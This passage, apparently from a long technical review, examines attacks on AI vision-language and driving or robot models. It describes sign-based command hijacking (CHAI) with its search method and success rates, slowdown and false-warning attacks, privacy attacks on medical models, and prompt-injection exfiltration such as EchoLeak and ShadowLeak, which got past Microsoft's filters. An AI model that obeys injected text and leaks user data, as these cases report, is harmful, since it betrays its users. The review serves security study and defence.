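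Some evidence, however, suggests that the language component contributes to the risk. If LeapVAD did mention the pedestrian and still recommended accelerating, better detection alone would not have fixed the error. In the backdoor study, attacks were on average more successful on LLaVA-1.5, whose language model the researchers retrained, than on MiniGPT-4, whose language model they left unchanged. Ni and colleagues think the retraining may explain this, but the two models also differ in other ways. Language also makes it possible to inject prompts through readable signs.

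How a model is trained may matter more than whether it includes a language model. Bin Jahlan and colleagues' full attack affected Dolphins less than the general VLMs, and they suggest that training on driving scenes gave Dolphins some resistance. The difference could also come from how they measured success, since a model with a small driving vocabulary may reuse the same words whatever the image shows. None of these studies tested the same patch on one driving system with and without its language model, which would be the most direct test.

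Language also takes time to generate, so long answers can delay a driving model's response. Bin Jahlan and colleagues review a study by Liu and colleagues (2025) in which a faint reflection triggered a backdoor and made a driving VLM write very long answers. A car travelling at 85 km/h covers about 24 metres in each second of delay.

### Models that output movements

Researchers judging an attack on a VLA such as XPENG's have to measure the vehicle's steering, its braking or the route it completes. Bin Jahlan and colleagues review work on robot VLAs by Jones and colleagues (2025), where text similar to that used to break chatbots' safety rules gave an attacker lasting control over the robot's actions. The review also describes AdvEDM, an attack that adds or removes selected objects in a model's view and leaves the rest of the scene intact. The attacked models produced valid but wrong actions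 in both driving and robot-arm tasks.

These results show that attacks can affect a model's actions, but they don't show how often a poster would succeed against a production VLA. CAD, a black-box attack on VLMs, was tested in conditions closer to those of a moving vehicle. Bin Jahlan and colleagues report that it reduced how much of a route a driving system completed. Promptfoo, a company that catalogues AI attacks, lists two small robot vehicles, JetBot and LIMO, among the affected systems, but has no record of an independent reproduction of the results.

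### What a production car may add

The patch comparison was partly funded by BMW but tested none of the other protections a production car may have, which include lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), radar, detailed maps and an emergency brake that follows fixed rules. A flat poster made to fool a camera has no obvious effect on a lidar measurement of a pedestrian several metres away from it. The emergency brake could also act after the VLM has failed. A car travelling at 30 km/h on a dry road can brake to a stop in about 5 metres, so a separate system that detects the pedestrian at 10 metres has about 0.6 seconds to start braking.

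However, extra sensors can fail together. Gupta and Passerone describe an attack that sends false lidar signals consistent with the camera image. Researchers tested it on five models that combine the two sensors. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 attack studies, cites an experiment in which physical objects interfered with camera, lidar and radar at once and got past the checks between them. Such attacks require more than a poster, such as laser equipment or specially shaped objects.

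Some cars, such as Volkswagen's camera-only ID.UNYX 08, don't have these sensors. Research on cars that do combine sensors is limited. Khan and colleagues found that few of the 48 studies attacked the combined system and that there was little testing in real traffic. For the three VLM systems in the patch comparison, Fernandez and colleagues leave closed-course tests with physical displays to future work.

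## Tests of written signs on drones and robotic vehicles

An attacker can show a vehicle's camera a sign with words on it instead of computing a patch. *CHAI* (command hijacking against embodied AI), by Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), tested such signs on drone software, driving software and a small robotic vehicle. Embodied AI is AI that controls a machine. They presented the work in 2026 at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning. The signs changed GPT-4o's decision in most of the pictures, but the results are weaker evidence about vehicles on sale than the headline figures suggest.

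### What the attacker knows and controls

The attacker is an outsider who can print a sign or show text on a screen. He can't touch the vehicle, break into its software or alter the camera feed. He can clear the screen afterwards and leave no evidence. He has only black-box access to the model, which means he can send it pictures and read its answers. He also knows the task prompt, the designer's standing instructions to the model. Burbano and colleagues argue that these instructions leak or that product documents often disclose them.

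The attacker can't know exactly which picture the camera will take, because distance, angle and light change as the vehicle moves. CHAI therefore looks for one sign that works on many pictures, by maximising:

S(w, a) = Σ 1[f(p, g(Iᵢ, w, a)) = tᵢ]

For each picture Iᵢ, the function g pastes in a sign with wording w and appearance a. The model f receives the edited picture and the task prompt p. The bracket is 1 if the model gives tᵢ, the answer the attacker wants, and 0 otherwise, so S is the number of pictures on which the sign works.

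Testing every phrase in every colour is impractical, so the search has two stages. A language model first suggests short phrases, receives the target model's answers, and suggests more. A second program then tests a random batch of wording and colour combinations, keeps the best, and draws the next batch mostly from similar ones. The researchers also tried a white-box version on InternVL, but it did no better.

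### Landing, driving and tracking

In the first task, a drone has to make an emergency landing on one of two roofs, and the attacker's sign is on the crowded one. The second task uses DriveLM, a driving system that receives images from six cameras and asks a model a series of questions before choosing an action. The third uses CloudTrack, which lets a drone find an object from a written description. The drone is looking for a police patrol car, and the sign is on a civilian car.

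The tests used a little over 100 pictures, with the drone pictures taken from a simulator and the driving pictures from nuScenes. The researchers tested GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, a small model that anyone can download. They counted an attack as successful if the model gave the attacker's chosen answer, though the model sometimes gave that answer even without a sign in the picture.

| Task | Model | No sign, new pictures | Sign, pictures used to design it | Sign, new pictures |
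|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | GPT-4o | 0% | 72.8% | 71.4% |
| Drone landing | InternVL | 21.9% | 66.4% | 52.2% |
| Driving | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.8% | 81.9% |
| Driving | InternVL | 33.1% | 54.7% | 51.3% |
| Tracking | GPT-4o | 0% | 92.0% | 91.0% |
| Tracking | InternVL | 15.0% | 92.5% | 66.5% |

GPT-4o almost never made the dangerous choice without a sign, and the signs worked about as well on new pictures as on those used to design them. The evidence for InternVL is weaker because, on the driving task, it gave the attacker's answer for a third of the new pictures even without a sign, and adding the sign raised that rate by only 18 percentage points. The researchers report an uncertainty of 15 or 16 points either way for the rates with and without the sign, so the two ranges overlap.

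Published accounts disagree about two of the figures. The paper's introduction and UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* both give a success rate of up to 95.5% for tracking, but no result in the paper's tables is higher than 92.5%. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2026) give a maximum of 92% in their conference slides, also titled *CHAI*, and that figure is safer to cite. For the drone landing, the university gives 68.1% and the paper 72.8%. The university doesn't explain its figure, which matches none of the paper's landing results. The difference hardly matters, since the paper gives a range of about seven points for its own figure.

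The 81.8% comes from GPT-4o's answers to DriveLM's questions about photographs. No car was involved, though the university also describes the figure as success "on driverless cars".

The researchers ran one closed-loop test, in the drone simulator AirSim. Without a sign, the drone always landed on the clear roof. With a sign on the debris-covered roof, it landed there in 92% of runs. The researchers replayed the same flight path each time, so the result covers only one approach to one pair of roofs. They don't state the number of runs.

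### A printed sign in a corridor

For the physical test, the team used a small research vehicle with a front camera and parked a second one in its way, so the right command was to stop. They attached a printed sign to the parked vehicle or placed the sign to one side, and varied the lighting and positions.

| Model | No sign | Sign on the parked vehicle | Sign to one side |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 88% | 93% |
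| InternVL | 17% | 54% | 42% |

The signs still worked after printing, in poor light and with lens distortion. Burbano and colleagues define success as a command that makes the vehicle drive into the obstacle, and UC Santa Cruz lists crashing into another vehicle among the unsafe decisions. But the researchers calculated these success rates from photographs taken by the vehicle's camera, and they don't report how many collisions occurred, if any.

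In one case, GPT-4o's written explanation mentioned the obstacle and the danger of a collision, but then cited the sign as evidence that it was safe to go.

The comparison without an attack had no sign. A sign with harmless words would have been a better control because it would have shown whether the wording caused the change. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) used such a control in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*. They photographed a robot arm's workspace with fruit, vegetables, three baskets and a printed note on the table. A harmless greeting never produced the wrong outcome. Twenty misleading notes, which they had not optimised, succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B.

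The arm never moved in that study. The researchers also repeated each combination of note, layout and command ten times at a setting that makes answers nearly identical, so the 5,670 trials provide less evidence than the same number of independent trials would. But the control makes it unlikely that just any piece of paper in view would have confused the models.

### Three signs at a crossing

Burbano and colleagues show why a search is needed, using the example of a car that has stopped while pedestrians cross in front of it. Someone holds up a sign telling the car to go, but DriveLM, running on GPT-4o, still chooses to stop. A second sign gives the same order in different words and also fails. A third sign uses the same words as the second in slightly different colours, and the system tells the car to proceed.

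A person would read the second and third signs the same way. An engineer who tried only the first two might have concluded that the system was safe from attacks using signs at this crossing. An attacker can't tell in advance which sign will work either, so access to the target model is very valuable to him.

Chance could also explain the example. GPT-4o's answers vary between attempts, and the researchers don't state how many times they tested each sign. If colour made no difference and every sign worked one time in three, two failures followed by a success would occur about 15% of the time (2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3).

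Better evidence comes from a test with one half of the search switched off at a time. These are the success rates with GPT-4o, counting only the order to proceed in the driving task.

| Task | Only colours optimised | Only wording optimised | Both optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 6% | 26% | 73% |
| Driving | 58% | 66% | 84% |
| Tracking | 0% | 87% | 92% |

Wording mattered more than colour in all three tasks. Colour added 47 points to the landing attack but only 5 to the tracking attack, and some of that gain may have come from the choice of phrase. The researchers tried every phrase on their list in plain colours for the middle column. If that column's figure is an average, the full search also benefited from picking the best phrase. According to UC Santa Cruz, it is still unclear why appearance can decide the outcome.

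The operator's instructions can also change the result. When Samarakoon and colleagues spelled out the sorting rule in the command to the robot, the notes unexpectedly worked more often than when the command named only the destination. The success rate was 32% rather than 19% with GPT-4o, and 41% rather than 21% with Gemini. This seems to be because some of the notes could rewrite the rule once it was explicit.

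### SceneTAP, rain and other languages

The main earlier method designs a separate text for every picture. *SceneTAP* (Cao, Xing and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-4o choose a misleading phrase and a natural place for it, such as a wall or a shirt, and then used an image generator to paint it in. On questions about road scenes, this raised GPT-4o's rate of wrong answers from 47.1% to 73.4%, while placing text in the centre of the picture raised it only to 50.9%. Cao and colleagues also printed texts and photographed them in four real scenes, but they show these as examples and give no success rate.

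Burbano and colleagues adapted SceneTAP to their own tasks. With GPT-4o, it succeeded on 6% of the landing pictures, compared with 73% for CHAI, and on 77% of the tracking pictures, compared with 92% for CHAI. The comparison favours CHAI because it can test many signs on the target model, while SceneTAP plans its text without that feedback. SceneTAP also tries to make the text blend in.

When the researchers had CHAI design a sign for a single view in the landing task, success rose to 84% on the pictures it had used but fell to 48% on new ones. An attacker who doesn't control the camera's position would do better with the more general sign.

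To test bad weather, they applied a digital rain filter to the landing and tracking pictures. GPT-4o's rate stayed at about 72% for landing and fell from 91% to 80% for tracking. InternVL's rate rose by 10 points in both tasks. Rain is unlikely to make a sign more convincing, so those rises are probably due to chance. UC Santa Cruz describes tests in heavy rain as future work.

Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also redirected DriveLM. The researchers report one example of each and no success rate. A foreign language could help an attacker because passers-by who can't read the sign are less likely to report it. In another single example, GPT-4o followed the attacker's sign instead of a real stop sign that was also in view.

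In CHAI, "transferability" means that a sign also works on new pictures. CHAI doesn't report testing a sign designed for GPT-4o on InternVL, or the reverse, so it doesn't show what happens when an attacker guesses the wrong model. Samarakoon and colleagues partly answer this question, because they showed the same 20 notes on the robot arm's table to GPT-4o, Gemini and Qwen. Two notes often worked on all three models, with average success rates of 80% and 67%. Another worked every time on Gemini with two of the three commands, but never on GPT-4o or Qwen.

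### Signs that delay the answer

A sign can also do harm by delaying a decision without changing it. In *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, Han, Wu and Chen (2026) designed signs that make a model write a very long chain of reasoning before it answers. An answer with five times as many tokens takes roughly five times as long.

The researchers, from Michigan Technological University, developed the signs on the model Gemma3-27B. They then pasted the four best into 3,000 new road photographs from BDD100K and compared response times with and without them. They also printed a sign on A3 paper and placed it about two metres from a stationary robotic vehicle in an office.

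A car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres (50,000 / 3,600) in each second of delay. The last two columns show the delay that one in 20 attacked pictures exceeded, and how far the car would travel in that time.

| Model | Slowdown on photographs, by sign | Slowdown with the printed sign | Delay exceeded by 1 in 20 | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 2.25 to 6.96 times | 2.03 times | 37 s | 510 m |
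| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.81 to 3.11 times | 2.06 times | 70 s | 970 m |
| Kimi-VL | 1.15 to 2.24 times | 4.74 times | 30 s | 410 m |

The nearly sevenfold slowdown is a best case for the attacker. Han and colleagues list Gemma3-27B as both the model used to build the signs and the model tested, although Help Net Security's *An AI overthinking attack can tie a robot up* describes the two as closely related models. Only the photographs were new in the test. The results for Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL better indicate what an attacker could achieve without knowing the model.

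The size of the effect is uncertain. On a subset of 100 photographs, and with a different averaging method, one sign slowed Gemma3 by a factor of 16.75. Kimi-VL was the least affected model on photographs and the most affected in the office, though the office test covered a single scene with three repeats. The evidence that the wording causes the delay is clearer, because a long paragraph about an unrelated subject left response times almost unchanged, at 0.97 to 1.04 times normal.

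The distances in the table are not stopping distances. In one example, a model took 8.2 seconds to answer when the picture contained the unrelated paragraph and 47.7 seconds when it contained an attack sign. At 50 km/h, a vehicle would travel 114 metres before even the faster answer arrived, so nobody could rely on this model to brake for a pedestrian, even without an attack. The attack is more relevant to slower decisions, such as which way a delivery robot should go around an obstacle.

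Han and colleagues suggest limiting the time or length of an answer and switching to a simpler procedure when the model reaches the limit. They didn't test this, but Help Net Security calls the fix almost free. It is hard to decide what the simpler procedure should do. If a robot stops whenever its time runs out, an attacker can still stop it with a sign, although it will stop promptly.

### False alarms

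An attacker may only want to stop a robot. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, studied attacks that do this through sound, which some robots transcribe and pass to the model as text. They simulated a household robot that received a picture, its instructions and a microphone transcript, and added short, false safety warnings to the transcript. A real attacker could play such warnings through a hidden loudspeaker.

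The researchers tested four models, including Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5-Nano, all newer than those in the CHAI study. Across all models and defences, a single warning stopped the robot in 2% to 34% of trials, depending on the phrase. In longer conversations, the rate reached 98.3% in the worst case. Two different warnings were at least twice as effective as the same one repeated, apparently because the models treated them as independent evidence of danger. Warnings that the models could check against the camera image, such as one about a spill on the floor, rarely worked.

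The researchers tried several system prompts that told the model to be more sceptical. Every prompt that made the attacks less successful also made the robot less responsive to real hazards. The decisions were simulated and based on computer-generated pictures, but the same dilemma would arise with a warehouse robot, which has to stop when a stranger shouts.

Pixel changes can have the same effect as a false warning. Steinberg and Gal cite FreezeVLA, an attack that makes a vision-language-action (VLA) model stop producing actions and has a reported success rate of 76.2%.

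### Reading a sign without obeying it

Burbano and colleagues tested no defences, but they propose filtering text in the picture, training models to disregard it, and using methods with mathematical guarantees. The obvious filter covers all the words. When Samarakoon and colleagues did this in their photographs, no note succeeded on any model. A robot sorting fruit can manage without reading, but a car has to read and obey road signs, including the temporary ones that workers hold up. It also can't require proof of who put up a sign on a public street.

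A less drastic defence is to tell the model to ignore text in the scene. This instruction reduced the attack success rate from 29.4% to 0.3% with Gemini, but only from 27.0% to 6.7% with GPT-4o.

In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), a real robot arm controlled by GPT-4o was told to pack a toy and did so despite a handwritten warning that the paint was wet. In another trial, it refused a reasonable request because of a few words in a nearby artwork. These are single cases, but they suggest that a model that disregards every sign would also be unsafe. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) argues that a robot needs rules about what a sign is allowed to change, in addition to a way to detect malicious text.

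### From GPT-4o to a production vehicle

These attacks are a concern because they need only a cheap printed sign, and the attacker doesn't have to break into anything. Alvaro Cardenas, a leader of the CHAI study, told UC Santa Cruz that he expects vision-language models to play a major role in robots that interact with people. Better models may not solve the problem. Burbano and colleagues think their signs worked better on GPT-4o than on InternVL because GPT-4o is better at reading text. If so, models that read better could make vehicles easier to redirect, although the newer Gemini model in the surgical video test resisted false text better than its predecessor.

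These rates may not apply to vehicles on sale, first because the researchers used general-purpose models, GPT-4o and InternVL, without training them for driving or flying. They note in defense that some commercial drone controllers accept such models, and they argue that task-specific training doesn't by itself remove the weakness, though they left that question to future work. CHAI also targets the written command that a model issues before the vehicle moves. A VLA such as XPENG's may issue no such command, and none of these studies tested whether a sign would influence its steering directly.

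A real attacker might also not know the prompt. In the tracking task, the search used the description of the wanted police car to choose the words for the decoy. An attacker without that description would have to guess what the drone was looking for, and the researchers didn't measure how much less effective the signs would then be.

Some production cars have extra sensors and emergency brakes that could prevent a collision after the model has obeyed a sign, but these would help less with the drone tasks. Lidar might detect people on a roof, but distance sensors cannot show which of two cars belongs to the police.

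## Experiments on extracting private information

The attacks described so far aimed to change what a model wrote or did. An attacker may instead seek private information in a model's training data, a picture, or the records an assistant can read.

| Aim | Who could do it | What he needs first | Data used in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find out whether a record was in the training data | A specialist | At least part of the record, and access to the model | Medical images and health records |
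| Match an anonymous scan to a person | A programmer, in some cases with free software | Another scan or a photograph of the person | Chest X-rays and head scans |
| Work out where a photograph was taken | Anyone with a chatbot | The photograph | Street View pictures, not recordings from customers' cars |
| Make an assistant send out data | A skilled attacker | A way to get a message or image to the assistant | Email, calendars and office documents |

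### Guessing whether a record was in the training data

Membership inference means working out whether a given record was in a model's training data. It works because models are often slightly more confident about records they were trained on. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who submits a patient's X-ray and notes the model's confidence in its diagnosis. The attacker then compares this with the confidence of similar models, either trained for the purpose or downloaded, to judge whether the target model was probably trained on the X-ray.

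To measure how well this works for a single record, Knolle and colleagues trained many models, some with the record and some without it:

AUC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²))

Here μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of confidence, in log-odds, for models trained with the record, μ₀ and σ₀ are the same for models trained without it, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The AUC is the probability that a model trained with the record is more confident than one trained without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If the means are 3 and 2, or about 95% and 88% confidence, the AUC is 0.92 when both standard deviations are 0.5, but only 0.76 when both are 1.

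The attacker already has the X-ray, so he learns only that the patient was in the training data. This may be harmless if the data came from the general population. But Knolle and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts whether a cancer treatment will work, where being in the training data reveals that a person has cancer.

A test can have few false alarms and still be wrong most of the time, because most people the attacker checks were never in the training data. The share of flagged records that really were in it is:

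share correct = m × t / (m × t + (1 − m) × f)

In this formula, m is the share of candidates who are members, t is the share of members that the test flags, and f is the share of non-members that it flags by mistake. Suppose an attacker checks 100,000 people, of whom 1% are members, with a test that flags 5% of members and 0.1% of non-members. It flags 50 of the 1,000 members and 99 of the 99,000 non-members, so about a third of the people it flags are members. If half of the candidates were members, as in many laboratory experiments, 98% of the people flagged by the same test would be members.

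### Tests on vision-language models

Several researchers have reported high success rates on general VLMs. In *Single-Sample Black-Box Membership Inference Attack*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked LLaVA-1.5 to describe 600 pictures and measured how closely each description matched its picture, expecting closer matches for pictures from the training data. The attack needed only the model's written answers and reached an AUC of 0.821. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Vision-Language Models*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) reported an AUC above 0.8 on LLaVA for an easier task, in which the attacker judges a set of five samples together.

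The 0.821 probably reflects visible differences between the member and non-member pictures, and has little to do with what the model remembers. In the benchmark Li and colleagues used, the non-member pictures date from after the model's training. Miyamoto, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *OpenLVLM-MIA*, separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.949 by analysing the pictures without querying the VLM. *Revisiting Data Auditing in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a similar check, in which a small image classifier trained on 300 pictures did better than most published attacks.

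Miyamoto and colleagues then built a VLM entirely from public data, so that they knew exactly which pictures it had trained on. They tested existing attacks on 6,000 pictures, half from the training data and half from outside it, with the two halves matched by source and period. The attacks did about as well as guessing at telling the two groups apart. However, the model's image encoder had trained on about 2.3 billion image-text pairs, so a single picture would have had little influence on it. A hospital that adapts a model to a few thousand of its own scans may face a higher risk.

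In *Revealing Training Data Exposure in Vision–Language Large Models via Parameter Gradients*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could identify records used to train medical models. Their method measures how a model's internal values would change if it trained on a record, since records from the training data tend to produce more consistent changes. They tested each model on 1,000 records from its training data and 1,000 records outside it.

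| Model | Members and non-members from the same dataset | AUC | Members caught with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | No | 0.661 | 13.5% |
| BiomedCLIP | No | 0.665 | 23.8% |
| PubmedCLIP | Yes | 0.810 | 26.3% |
| Qwen2-VL, fine-tuned on medical images | Yes | 0.801 | 14.5% |

The AUC was higher in the two tests that drew both groups from the same dataset, so differences between datasets don't seem to explain the results. The fine-tuned model most closely resembles a hospital's situation, because Zhu and colleagues adapted it to only 1,000 examples. They attribute its high AUC to models retaining recent training data better than earlier data. Larger versions of the model also leaked more information, with an AUC of 0.878 for the version with 7 billion parameters (internal values).

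Even so, an attacker could do little with these detection rates. If 1% of 100,000 candidates were members, the LLaVA-Med test would correctly flag 135 members and wrongly flag 4,950 non-members, so about one flag in 38 would be right. The method also requires white-box access and some records already known to be in the training data. Zhu and colleagues designed it for auditors and regulators, who might have both. On the fine-tuned model, the best method that used only the model's outputs had an AUC of 0.588.

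Scans of different people look so similar that false matches are likely. In *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026) searched 1.85 million published medical figures for near-copies of images used to test medical VLMs. With the stricter of two image encoders, they flagged 4.2% of the images in one test set. They inspected the 20 flagged images by eye and found that, with one possible exception, the matches showed the same type of scan from the same angle but different patients. Two of their four methods for detecting leaked test data also flagged BLIP-2, an older model that could not plausibly have trained on that data.

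### Patients at higher risk

An attack's low average success rate can hide a few patients whose records are easy to detect. Knolle and colleagues trained 200 classifiers, not VLMs, on each of seven medical datasets, including chest X-rays, mammograms and emergency records. Across all records, the attack did little better than guessing, but in every dataset it worked far better on a small group of patients.

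The size of this group depended heavily on the model. In a collection of skin photographs, no image had an AUC of 0.95 or more with a small network. With a much larger network, the share was one in 1,000 when the images were 64 pixels wide and one in 10 when they were 128 pixels wide. Knolle and colleagues attribute the increase to model capacity, but the rise from one in 1,000 to one in 10 came with the same type of network and more detailed images, so resolution probably matters too. The photographs came from public atlases without patient identifiers, so the researchers had to count each image as a separate patient.

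People with unusual records were often at greater risk. Mammograms with signs of possible cancer were about 13 times as common among the most vulnerable 1% of records as in the whole dataset, even though the models only predicted breast density. Among the most vulnerable emergency records, patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, appeared more than twice as often as expected. Some patients remained easy to detect even when the attacker knew only basic details such as age, sex, symptoms and vital signs.

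These tests used models that the researchers had trained themselves. They also attacked two publicly available chest X-ray models, using a single borrowed model for comparison, and reached AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. This method needs no expensive hardware. In each case, the members of the training set came from one hospital and the non-members from another, so the attack may have partly detected differences between the hospitals. Knolle and colleagues argue that a real attacker would also face such differences.

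Extracting a record's contents from a model is harder than detecting that the record was in its training data. In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026), Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues tested this on language models trained on hospital records without images. They gave each patient a random yes-or-no label, which a model could know only by memorising it. For patients in the training data, the AUC for recovering the label reached only 0.549. Nearly all the labels could be recovered from a model deliberately overtrained on 1,000 patients, so the test could detect strong memorisation. In *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025), Nemecek, Yun and colleagues also found limited but measurable leakage in early results on clinical language models.

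### Matching anonymous scans to people

Hospitals usually remove names before sharing scans for research or training, but the anatomy in a scan can also identify a patient. In *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature* (2022), Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues trained a network to judge whether two chest X-rays show the same person. They used a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients and kept the test patients separate from the training patients.

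The network reached an AUC of 0.994. When it ranked other X-rays by similarity, the top match showed the right person 99.6% of the time, and up to 94.4% of the time on collections from other sources. One version still recognised 86% of pairs taken 12 years apart, and new diseases made little difference. The network relied mainly on anatomy such as the shape of the lungs and ribs.

An attacker needs a second X-ray from someone he can already name, for example from a stolen file. If the shared collection also contains that person's diagnoses, he can then read them. But the ranking always produces a top match, even if the person isn't in the collection. The network's yes-or-no judgement doesn't fully solve this problem, because it wrongly matched 1.8% of pairs from different people. At that rate, comparing one X-ray with the whole collection would produce about 2,000 false matches.

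Replacing scans with vectors, as medical retrieval systems do, doesn't make them anonymous either. In *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI*, Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026) tested five public image encoders on brain scans. None had been trained to identify people. With the most revealing encoder, the vector closest to that of a given scan came from the same person up to 99% of the time in a group of 69 people, and more than 90% of the time in a group of 150. The smaller group had about ten scans per person, so each search had several possible correct answers.

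Head scans carry a further risk because software can rebuild a face from them and compare it with photographs. *Demystifying the likelihood of reidentification in neuroimaging data* (Jwa, Koyejo and Poldrack, 2024) reviews two such tests by Schwarz and colleagues. In 2019, Microsoft's face-recognition software matched 70 of 84 volunteers to their MRI scans. By 2021, a newer version matched 97% of 157 volunteers.

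Microsoft has since restricted access to its face-recognition services, but free alternatives remain. In *Measuring the Potential Risk of Re‐identification of Imaging Research Participants*, Prakaashana, Savvides and colleagues (2025) used free software to correctly match 58% to 59% of 182 volunteers. In *Multisite Comparison of MRI Defacing Software Across Multiple Cohorts*, nine human raters matched an average of 64.9% of the rebuilt faces to the right photographs.

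Removing the face from a scan before sharing it cut the raters' success to between 4% and 14%, depending on the software. It also sharply reduced the accuracy of automatic matching, although an attacker can recover some of that accuracy by filling the gap with an average face. Jwa and colleagues simulated how both methods would perform if the attacker had to choose from more people. They based the group sizes on the Pittsburgh area, which has roughly 6,500 Black women aged 25 to 29 and 865,000 adults aged 20 to 49.

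| People to choose from | Correct matches with the face removed | Correct matches with an average face added |
|---|---|---|
| 157 | 9.6% | 37.6% |
| 6,500 | 0.8% | 8.6% |
| 70,000 | 0.2% | 2.4% |
| 865,000 | 0.03% | 0.6% |

The simulation used random numbers in place of real faces, so the exact rates are uncertain. Its results are also less reassuring for a volunteer whose colleague or relative knows which study they joined, because the colleague or relative only has to search that study's scans rather than a whole city. *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* similarly notes that it is easier to find a known person in a dataset than to name the person in an unknown scan.

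Removing the face from a scan also leaves the brain, which can still identify the person. Bajar and colleagues cite an earlier test in which they compared brain features and re-identified people 66% to 73% of the time after removing the faces from the scans. This method requires another brain scan of the same person, which is much harder to get than a photograph.

### Guessing where a photograph was taken

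Finding out where a photograph was taken requires no programming, unlike the attacks on scans, because anyone can upload the photograph to a chatbot and ask. Deleting the location stored in the file doesn't remove visual clues such as road markings, sign styles and vegetation. *Where on Earth?* (2025) describes a test built around such clues and warns that stalkers could use models' ability to locate photographs.

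*Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models* (Jay, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested how accurately general-purpose VLMs could infer a location from a single Google Street View image. Many of the models had a median error under 300 km, although they had not been trained specifically for this task.

A typical guess, 300 km off, would not lead a stalker to a house, since a circle with that radius is larger than the United Kingdom. But half of the guesses were closer than the median, and it doesn't show how many were close enough to identify a street. The models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may well do better.

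A model's error in kilometres also doesn't show whether it is better than a person at locating pictures. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes a dataset built from real games of GeoGuessr, in which players guess where a street picture was taken. Records like these could provide a human benchmark. However, a model can be a privacy risk without beating an expert player, because it can help people without that skill work out where a picture was taken.

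Recordings from a car's cameras resemble Street View pictures, so deleting the GPS data from a leaked clip may not hide the route. The risk comes from outsiders who obtain the clip, since the carmaker may already have the car's location and gains little from inferring it from the video.

Images can reveal personal attributes as well as places. Bajar and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the vectors of brain scans, and it identified the patient's recorded sex with a balanced accuracy of 90.9% in one dataset and 95.5% in the other, without needing another scan of the same person. Inferring someone's health or income from a holiday photograph would be a very different task, so these figures don't indicate how well a chatbot could do it.

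### Making an assistant send out data

An assistant with access to private files can leak them even if its training data contained nothing sensitive. An attacker uses prompt injection to make the assistant look up the information and send it back.

The security company Trail of Bits demonstrated this with an image in August 2025. Its *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) explains how an attacker can exploit the way AI systems shrink large images. Some shrinking methods keep only one pixel from each small block, while others average neighbouring pixels with unequal weights. An attacker can therefore alter the pixels that most affect the smaller version, so that hidden text appears only there. In the skin-cancer tests, by contrast, shrinking could make the injected text unreadable.

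The user uploads a picture that looks harmless. TechRadar's *AI chatbot users beware* describes a demonstration in which Google's Gemini command-line tool followed text hidden in such a picture and sent the user's calendar data to an outside email address. The tool was connected to Zapier, a service that links applications. According to CyberInsider's *invisible image hack tricks ai tools into leaking sensitive user data*, a setting in that connection approved the tool's actions automatically, so the user had no chance to refuse.

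Trail of Bits also lists Gemini's web interface, Google Assistant and Genspark among the systems vulnerable to image-scaling attacks. The calendar theft shows that such an attack is possible but doesn't provide a success rate. It is unclear whether Google has changed how its products resize images. TechRadar's headline warns of hackers hiding malware in images, which overstates a demonstration by researchers.

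EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that can search a company's emails and documents. Attackers could exploit it without the user uploading anything. *EchoLeak* (2025) describes how researchers at Aim Labs sent an email containing hidden instructions. When Copilot later used the email to answer a question, it also gathered private information and put it into the web address of an image. The user's email or chat program loaded the image automatically, which sent the information to the attacker. The instructions were text and the image served only to send out the information, so this was not a visual prompt injection.

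The EchoLeak attack got past several of Microsoft's protections, including a filter for prompt injections and a system that removed outside links. Microsoft rated the vulnerability's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw and knew of no attacks on customers.

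*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar, earlier flaw in Copilot, discovered in February 2024. That attack also began with an email, but it required the user to click a link. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024. EchoLeak required no click, so training staff to avoid suspicious links would not have stopped it.

Attacks of this kind can also be hard to detect afterwards. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, in which a hidden instruction in an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research tool collect data from a Gmail inbox and send it out. The researchers reported success in all their repeated tests. The data left from the AI provider's servers, so security software on the user's computer might have recorded nothing.

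Neither EchoLeak nor the image-scaling demonstration involved patient records or vehicle data. A hospital assistant would be vulnerable to the same kind of data theft if it read messages or images from outside, had access to patient records, and could send an email or load a web address. Restricting its permissions could prevent it from sending the data out, even if the model followed the attacker's instructions.

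## Privacy incidents recorded in healthcare

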